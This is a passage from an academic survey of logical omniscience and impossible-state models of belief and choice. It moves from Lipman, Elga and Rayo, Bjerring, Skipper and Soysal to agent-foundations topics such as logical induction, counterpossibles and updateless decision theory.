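Both conditions are necessary for what Lipman calls an extended expected-utility representation. They are also sufficient if the set of sentences contains at least one contradiction, or if preferences meet a weaker form of Savage's requirement that tastes not depend on the state. The agent then chooses as if it maximised expected utility over a set of subjective states that includes all the possible ones. After learning I, it considers only the states where I is true. Lipman also requires at least one possible state among these to have positive probability, since otherwise one could represent almost anything by ignoring the possible states.

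To illustrate the derivation, suppose Ragnar either walks or takes the bus to work. Let R be "it rains" and R′ a long sentence that is logically equivalent to it. Ragnar takes the bus if he is told R, with or without R′, but walks if he is told only R′, because he doesn't recognise that it is equivalent to R. For him, R is at least as informative as R′, but not the other way round. Lipman's method forms a state from each collection by merging all the collections that the agent recognises as equivalent to it. Starting from R, this gives the ordinary rainy state, where R and R′ are both true. Starting from R′, it gives an impossible state, where R′ is true and R is not. Ragnar doesn't rule out this state when he is told only R′, which explains why he walks.

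The theorem leaves a good deal unidentified. With the payoffs from Ragnar's earlier choice and some new invented probabilities, here are two representations of his preferences:

| | Rain | Impossible state | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version: probability | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Walk | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Bus | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Second version: probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Walk | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Bus | 3 | 4.6 | 4 |

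After Ragnar hears R′, both versions give 4 for walking and 3.8 for the bus. Before he hears anything, both give 4.5 and 3.9. We therefore can't tell from his choices whether he finds the impossible state very likely, or less likely but with a higher payoff for walking. Lipman uses this freedom in his proof. When there is a contradiction among the sentences, he gives every subjective state the same probability and works out payoffs in the impossible states that fit the preferences. The set of states is not unique either. In the first version, "it is dry" could be true or not true in Ragnar's impossible state.

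The theorem does not cover the ticket and the gift. They are the same function on possible states, and Lipman extends each function to the impossible states in only one way, so the two get the same payoffs there too. He can represent someone who reacts differently to equivalent pieces of information, but not someone who prefers the gift to the ticket. In his conclusion he suggests acts that attach consequences to sentences instead of states. Cozic's student needs something like this, and the rule of looking up T on the state's list is a simple version.

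Consistency also excludes a very common kind of limited reasoner. Suppose an agent with a fixed amount of time can infer J from I, or K from J, but not K from I. Then "at least as informative as" is not transitive, and no set of subjective states can represent this agent. As Lipman admits, it is also unclear whether anyone could observe enough of an agent's conditional preferences to test the model conclusively.

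An impossible state in the representation does not always indicate bad logic, either. Lipman considers agents who recognise every logical equivalence but violate Savage's sure-thing principle (roughly, that someone who would prefer one act to another whether or not an event occurs should prefer it before knowing whether the event occurs). Under mild conditions, he can still represent these agents as maximising expected utility by adding impossible states that list only what several possible states have in common.

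Minardi and Savochkin (2016) do obtain a unique set of subjective states from conditional preferences, but their agents' contingencies are coarser than the analyst's states, so one contingency can merge several possible states. Merging can represent Pierre, who has never thought about airports. It can't represent doubt about T, because T is true in every possible state.

### Tickets and instructions as the starting point

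Preferences over bets on sentences give a more direct test of which implications a person sees. The student prefers a ticket that pays if "p or not-p" is true to one that pays if T is true, even though "p or not-p" implies T. If she saw the implication, she would know that the second ticket pays whenever the first does and would have no reason to prefer the first. From enough choices like this, an economist can construct a set of subjective states, some inconsistent, that captures exactly the implications she sees. Cozic's model takes her states as given and includes no method for discovering them.

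The drawback is that this approach requires data on many choices. With fewer, one can't tell whether someone has failed to see an implication or has mishandled probabilities. The student's credences of 0.7 in T and 0.2 in not-T might come from a state like u2, or she might be careless with numbers.

A constructive theory of choice goes further and takes neither states nor outcomes as given. The agent ranks instructions, such as "if T, pay 100 euros; otherwise pay nothing". The ticket, the gift and "100 euros unless not-T" are three different instructions from the start. The theorist derives states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities from the ranking, so nobody has to decide beforehand what an act yields in an impossible state. Such a theory can explain why people respond differently to two descriptions of one event, whereas Cozic has to build the difference into the states. But many sets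 of states and outcomes will fit the same ranking, so a state where T fails in one of them is weak evidence that the student has any such state in mind.

### Elga and Rayo's divided minds

Neither alternative describes the student working through her table. Elga and Rayo set out to model this kind of thinking. They argue that a single set of credences cannot capture ordinary logical competence. A competent person should be at least as confident in B as in A whenever A obviously entails B. But a long proof is a chain of obvious steps, so if her confidence never falls at any step, she must be at least as confident in the conclusion as in the premise, even when the entailment between them is not obvious.

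Their remedy is to give one person several credence functions for different conditions. Someone may know how to spell "dreamt" and still fail to find a six-letter word ending in MT. She has access to the spelling when writing an essay, but not when searching for the word. A person should maximise expected utility using the credences for her present condition. Those credences must treat "not", "and" and "or" correctly only when applied to the sentences she is attending to.

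Elga and Rayo test this on Watson, to whom Moriarty offers a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following is true, where S is "it is sunny" and W "it is windy":

((S and not-W) or S) and (not-(W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

The sentence is a contradiction, because its first part is equivalent to S, its last part is equivalent to W, and its middle part denies that both hold. At first Watson thinks the sentence fairly likely to be true, and if he decided immediately he would take the bet and lose £5. Instead he attends to S and to not-W, and learns how the truth of "S and not-W" depends on them. Next he sees that the first part is true exactly when S is. He updates all his credence functions on each result, until the whole sentence has probability 0 and he declines the bet. At each stage, attending to a new part of the sentence is an option with an expected utility, which he can compare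 with that of betting at once or thinking about something else.

Elga and Rayo do this without impossible states. Each credence function is coherent and covers only possible worlds, including worlds where people use the word "and" differently. This makes a ticket's payoff easy to settle, since a ticket that pays if the sentence T is true pays nothing in a world where T, as people there use it, is false. But Watson's uncertainty now seems to be about language, though he thought he was reasoning about logic. Elga and Rayo answer that what he believes depends on the whole family of credence functions and the behaviour it predicts, so no single function has to represent his mistake.

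Elga and Rayo's model also needs a principled way to divide a mind into conditions. If the divisions are too fine, the theory becomes a list of how someone behaves in each situation. Elliott makes a similar objection to unrestricted impossible states. Even the restricted logic can be demanding. Dogramaci gave them the example of a poker player considering whether the next card is an ace and whether it is a heart. If she gives these credences of 4/52 and 13/52, and 1/52 to the ace of hearts, she must immediately give exactly 16/52 to "ace or heart". Working out whether more thought is worthwhile also takes thought, which threatens a regress. Elga and Rayo acknowledge this and accept that at some point one has to choose an option without first considering whether more thought is worthwhile.

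## How much logic the agent keeps, and logical uncertainty in agent foundations

If anything can be true in an impossible state, the student could be certain of "p and q" and still think p unlikely. Elliott's recipe works for those credences as well as for any others. But most people with an unfinished truth table miss remote consequences of their beliefs and seldom miss obvious ones. A natural repair is to exclude states with obvious contradictions and keep those whose contradictions take work to find.

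In a letter, the philosopher David Lewis drew this distinction between "blatantly" and "subtly" impossible situations, and admitted that he did not understand it. Bjerring makes the distinction precise and proves that the repair fails if every state is complete, meaning that each state makes either A or not-A true for every sentence A.

### Why complete states have no subtle contradictions

Bjerring defines a state as blatantly impossible if the sentences true there lead to a contradiction (a sentence and its negation) in at most one application of a rule of inference. The proof uses a language with "not" and "if", which are enough to define "and" and "or".

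Suppose a complete state obeys two rules for all sentences A and B. Not-A is true exactly when A is not, and "if A then B" is true exactly when A is not true or B is. Truth tables then reproduce the state's whole list from its basic sentences, working from shorter sentences to longer ones, so the state is possible. An impossible state must therefore break one of the rules somewhere, and a complete one can do so in only three ways:

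- A and not-A are both true, which is already a contradiction.
- "If A then B" and A are true, but B is not. Since the state is complete, not-B is true, and one step from the first two sentences gives B.
- "If A then B" is not true, although A is not true or B is. Since the state is complete, the negation of the conditional is true, along with not-A or B. A conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second false, so one step gives A and not-B, and one of these contradicts what the state already contains.

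Every complete impossible state is therefore blatantly impossible. Excluding blatantly impossible states leaves only possible ones, so the agent is omniscient again, at least about "not", "and" and "or". Counting contradictions two or three steps away as blatant would not help, since it would only exclude more states.

In the student's state u1, for example, Peirce's Law is false. For "if (if (if p then q) then p) then p" to be false, "if (if p then q) then p" must be true and p false. A true conditional with a false second part needs a false first part, so "if p then q" must be false. But that requires p to be true. If u1 is complete, it must violate one of these steps, and whichever it violates, a single inference leads to a contradiction.

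A defender of Cozic can answer that the contradiction is obvious only to someone looking at the right sentences. A complete state assigns truth values to infinitely many sentences, and the student hasn't checked them all. By Hacking's standard, she may keep u1 until she notices the contradiction. This seems right, but then her competence depends on what she has noticed, and no general rule about states will capture it.

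Allowing incomplete states is another possible solution. If u1 makes neither "if p then q" nor its negation true, the contradiction takes two steps to reach, so u1 is no longer blatantly impossible. But u1 then has a gap like the one in u2, which she should reject once she considers the sentence. Bjerring leaves open whether a satisfactory theory of incomplete states exists, but notes that they can't be too incomplete, since a competent person should rule out a state where "A and B" is true and nothing else is.

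### Reasoning in a limited number of steps

Incomplete states don't help if each state must include the trivial consequences of whatever is true there. Elga and Rayo's point about long proofs applies here too. Bjerring and Skipper's *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* shows that such a state must contain the conclusion of any proof whose premises it contains. The same holds for beliefs, so anyone who isn't logically omniscient fails to believe some trivial consequence of what she believes.

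Bjerring and Skipper conclude that competence is an ability to reach new beliefs. Suppose someone believes that it is raining and that the streets are wet if it is raining. She may not yet believe that the streets are wet, but if asked whether they are, she can infer it and say yes. Their model places no restrictions on impossible states and adds an operator meaning "after some reasoning of at most n steps". If she can believe p after one step and "if p then q" after two, she can believe q after four, because inferring q from them takes one more step.

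Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, extend this to credences, using probabilities over possible and impossible worlds much as in Cozic's model. Reasoning adds to an impossible state's list sentences that follow from it within n steps, and the state keeps its probability. They prove three main results:

- If B follows from A in n steps and the agent has credence x in A, some n-step reasoning will give her a credence of at least x in B.
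- If a logical truth has an n-step proof, some n-step reasoning will make her certain of it.
- If B follows from A in n steps, some n-step reasoning will make her certain of B on the supposition that A is true.

If Peirce's Law, T, has a six-step proof in the student's system, six steps can therefore raise her credence in T from 0.7 to 1 by adding T to the lists of u1 and u2. But the model only adds sentences and never removes them, so not-T stays on u1's list and she still has a credence of 0.2 in not-T after proving T. To correct this, the modeller would have to remove the states that now contain an explicit contradiction and rescale the probabilities of the rest, as Pettigrew does when someone rules out a state.

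Skipper and Bjerring think that Hacking was right not to require credences to respect even trivial inferences, but they complain that his standard excuses any incoherence, however glaring, that the person hasn't noticed. Their own model permits the same incoherence but describes the person as able to repair it. The philosophers Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the model covers what an agent can infer but not what she should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that someone who drew every inference within reach would fill her mind with trivialities, and that choosing which to draw is no more a job for formal epistemology than choosing which evidence to gather. This reply is less convincing for a theory of choice, because Good's theorem already provides a way to weigh the value of finishing a truth table against the effort.

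### Belief as what an agent can quickly compute

The number of steps is also a poor measure of difficulty. Soysal (2024), in *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, observes that a short proof can be hard to find when there are many possible next steps, while a conclusion with a very long proof is easy for someone who remembers it. Soysal also thinks a person who can immediately answer that the streets are wet already believes they are, since beliefs are supposed to explain what people are ready to do.

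In Soysal's model, each agent has an algorithm that takes a sentence and returns "yes", "no" or "don't know". The agent believes the sentence if the algorithm returns "yes" within a short time limit, perhaps a few seconds. The worlds she considers possible are those, possible or impossible, where all her quick "yes" sentences are true and none of her quick "no" sentences are. For example, Ola can know that 38,624 is composite without ever having thought about it, because she sees at once that it is even. If she needs three weeks to work out that 38,629 is prime, she doesn't believe it yet.

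Soysal captures competence with requirements that set no deadline. For instance, an agent who would eventually accept A and eventually accept B must eventually accept "A and B". This doesn't make her logically omniscient, because the delays add up. She may accept each part just within the time limit but need longer for the conjunction.

The model treats belief as all-or-nothing. Soysal suggests in a note that the algorithm could return numbers between 0 and 1 instead, but doesn't say how these numbers should relate to each other. Another field already had a theory of degrees of belief that may be incoherent at first but must eventually become coherent.

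### Logical induction

Agent foundations is the study of idealised agents that must reason about computations, including their own. Its researchers call the student's predicament logical uncertainty. *Logical Uncertainty* on LessWrong, a forum where much of this work appears, defines the term as probabilistic uncertainty about the implications of one's beliefs. A reading list on the forum includes Hacking and Lipman, two of Cozic's sources, but the field's best-known theory of logical uncertainty starts from a betting market.

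*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch and colleagues, describes a market with a daily price between 0 and 1 for each sentence. A share in a sentence is worth 1 euro if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so one can read the price as a credence. Meanwhile, a theorem prover publishes a growing list of proved sentences.

A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell, given the prices. It must be efficient, meaning its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its holdings have a value under each assignment of truth values that respects "not", "and" and "or" and makes all the sentences proved so far true. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

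Suppose the market had the student's credences, 0.7 in T and 0.2 in not-T. A trader could buy one share of each for 90 cents, and exactly one of them would be worth a euro. The trader could do this every day and earn 10 cents each time at no risk, so a logical inductor can't keep these prices forever. It can keep them for a thousand days, because a profit of 100 euros is still finite. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days.

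A similar argument shows that each price must converge. If the price of a sentence kept swinging from below 0.4 to above 0.6 and back, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices obey the probability axioms. Provable sentences have a price of 1, refutable ones have a price of 0, and sentences that the prover can never settle have a price in between.

Logical inductors also learn to predict theorems before the prover reaches them. If an efficient program prints one theorem a day, the price on day n of that day's theorem approaches 1 as n grows, even when the prover will need far longer than n days to reach it. For remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 1/10 if no efficient trader can find a pattern. A ticket that pays 10 euros for the right digit is then worth about 1 euro, a value the standard theory couldn't give in Savage's example.

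Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by giving an algorithm for one, though it is far too slow to use. The algorithm gives each trader a limited budget, combines them all into a single trader, and each day searches for prices at which that trader can't make a significant profit.

| | Cozic's model | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| What carries probability | Possible and impossible states | Sentences, through their prices |
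| Change over time | None, unless the modeller adds a rule | New prices every day |
| Limit on incoherence | The modeller's choice of states | No efficient trader can exploit the prices |
| Choice | Expected utility, once acts have consequences in impossible states | No theory of choice |

Cozic's impossible states can reproduce any finite set of credences, including a logical inductor's prices for any finite list of sentences on any one day. Logical induction adds a requirement on prices over the whole sequence of days. Neither theory puts much constraint on how coherent an agent should be on a given day, because Cozic's unrestricted states permit any credences and a logical inductor may have any prices that day if it does well enough later.

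### Why an agent might have to suppose the impossible

A further problem arises when an agent's decision is the result of a computation. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, considers a program playing the Prisoner's Dilemma once against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

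Causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by its causal effects, holds the copy's action fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the program should defect. Many decision theorists accept this. Soares and Fallenstein object that identical programs must give identical outputs, so the only possible results are that both cooperate and get 2 each, or both defect and get 1 each. In updateless decision theory, which they try to formalise, the program compares what would follow if its algorithm returned "cooperate" with what would follow if it returned "defect". The algorithm is deterministic, so one of these suppositions is logically impossible, and the program needs a way to evaluate counterpossibles.

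In one attempt, Soares and Fallenstein draw a diagram with a single node for the shared algorithm, change the output at that node, and trace the effects. For an opponent that copies the program's choice 80 per cent of the time and otherwise does the opposite, this should give expected payoffs of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. But someone has to draw the diagram, and Soares and Fallenstein don't know how an agent would recognise its own algorithm in another programming language, or how changing one algorithm's output should affect others that only resemble it.

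Their other attempt is a program that searches for proofs. It looks for an action that provably leads to the best outcome and, if it finds none, tries the next best outcome, and so on. Against a copy of itself, it finds no proof that either action leads to a payoff of 3, but it finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates.

This method can go badly wrong when used to advise a different program. Suppose that program always returns "low", although "medium" would pay more and "high" most of all. One can prove that it doesn't return "medium". In classical logic, a conditional with a false "if" clause is true, so one can also prove that if the program returns "medium", it gets the top payoff. If the search tries "medium" before "high", it recommends "medium". This can't lead to a bad choice when the program applies the method to itself. If it could prove that it won't take some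 action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome. It would then take either that action, contradicting the proof, or another that provably does as well. Soares and Fallenstein still find the failure troubling, and the method doesn't cover uncertain outcomes.

A similar puzzle on LessWrong involves a bet on whether the googolth digit of π is odd. One of the two answers is false, and anything follows from a falsehood, including that the bettor wins a billion dollars. If each answer has probability 1/2, the bet seems worth at least $500 million. Cozic's states avoid this conclusion because they are not closed under logic. In the state with the wrong answer, "I win a billion dollars" is true only if it is on the list. But someone has to decide what goes on the list, just as someone had to decide what the student's ticket pays in u2. Soares and Fallenstein face the same task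 when they ask which laws of logic fail if an algorithm returns something it doesn't in fact return.

The speculative blog post *Contaminated Worlds Theory* uses the supposition that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 to show that a false arithmetical supposition can be spelled out in many ways. Addition might have a single exception, "1048" might name another number, or every number might differ from itself. The post proposes discarding any supposition from which everything follows, which would leave only the action the theory actually recommends. An agent that could identify that action this way would have no alternatives to compare it with.

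### When the supposition is really impossible

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that most agents don't need counterpossibles. The article concerns functional decision theory, a close relative of the updateless theory that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. It calculates the expected utility of an act a as

Σ P(s, supposing my algorithm outputs a) × V(a, s),

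where the sum runs over the states s, and V is the value of doing a in s. If "my algorithm" refers in each state to whatever algorithm the agent has there, the supposition is an ordinary one, since the agent could have had a different algorithm. It becomes impossible only if the agent is certain which mathematical function it computes and would remain certain of this whatever the output. Few people know themselves so well, but a program that can read its own source code might.

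For such programs, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz worries that supposing the impossible breaks the probability axioms. If we suppose "A and not-A", then A and not-A should each get probability 1, but the axioms require their probabilities to sum to 1. Kocurek replies that the theorist's "not" and the agent's "not" can differ, as they did for the student. The axioms hold for sets of states, whatever probabilities the agent gives her sentences. Elliott's objection to those sets remains, but expected utility can still be calculated.

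Kocurek prefers to avoid impossible worlds and treat these suppositions as changes in what words mean, somewhat as Elga and Rayo do. With the philosopher Ethan Jerzak, Kocurek has shown that the two approaches give the same logic for a simple language of conditionals. An agent could then learn what follows from an impossible supposition by trying out reinterpretations that make it true. Kocurek admits that the reasonable reinterpretations vary with context, and has no general rule for choosing them.

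### Should an agent update on a digit of π?

Suppose a reliable predictor makes an offer about the millionth digit of π before the agent has computed it. If the digit is odd, the predictor will ask the agent for 1,000 euros. If it is even, the predictor will give the agent a million euros, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. If the agent considers odd and even equally likely, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 euros. The agent then computes the digit and finds that it is odd, and the predictor asks for the 1,000 euros.

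An agent that updates on the digit will refuse to pay, since it now assigns zero probability to getting the million. An updateless agent pays, because it chooses the best policy by its original probabilities and follows that policy whatever it learns. It cares about what would have happened if an ordinary coin had landed the other way, and when a digit of π replaces the coin, it gives weight to a state it has proved impossible. On Hacking's approach, a person should instead drop an impossible state as soon as she has ruled it out.

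The best argument for paying is that an agent expecting such offers would want to commit in advance, and it seems odd for a decision theory to recommend commitments that it will later advise breaking. But an agent that never updates on logic must keep its first guesses about mathematics forever. If it once gave some weight to a state where 2 + 2 = 5, it would have to keep making sacrifices for the sake of that state. One could let it learn some logic before fixing its probabilities, but it is hard to say how much, and if it had computed the digit first, it would never have agreed to pay.

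The offer also contains a counterpossible. If the digit is even, the predictor must work out what the agent would have done if it had proved the digit odd, although no correct proof of that exists. The predictor could look for the shortest proof that links an odd digit to paying or to refusing. This works if the agent's program is easier to analyse than the digit. But if the digit's value has a very short proof, the predictor can derive either answer from the contradiction almost at once, and the lengths of the proofs give little information about the agent.

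Logical induction doesn't settle how much logic the agent should keep. It gives the agent sensible probabilities before the computation, but once the prover outputs the digit, the probability of the wrong answer must go to 0. An updateless agent would need to keep its earlier probabilities, and the theory doesn't determine which day's to use.
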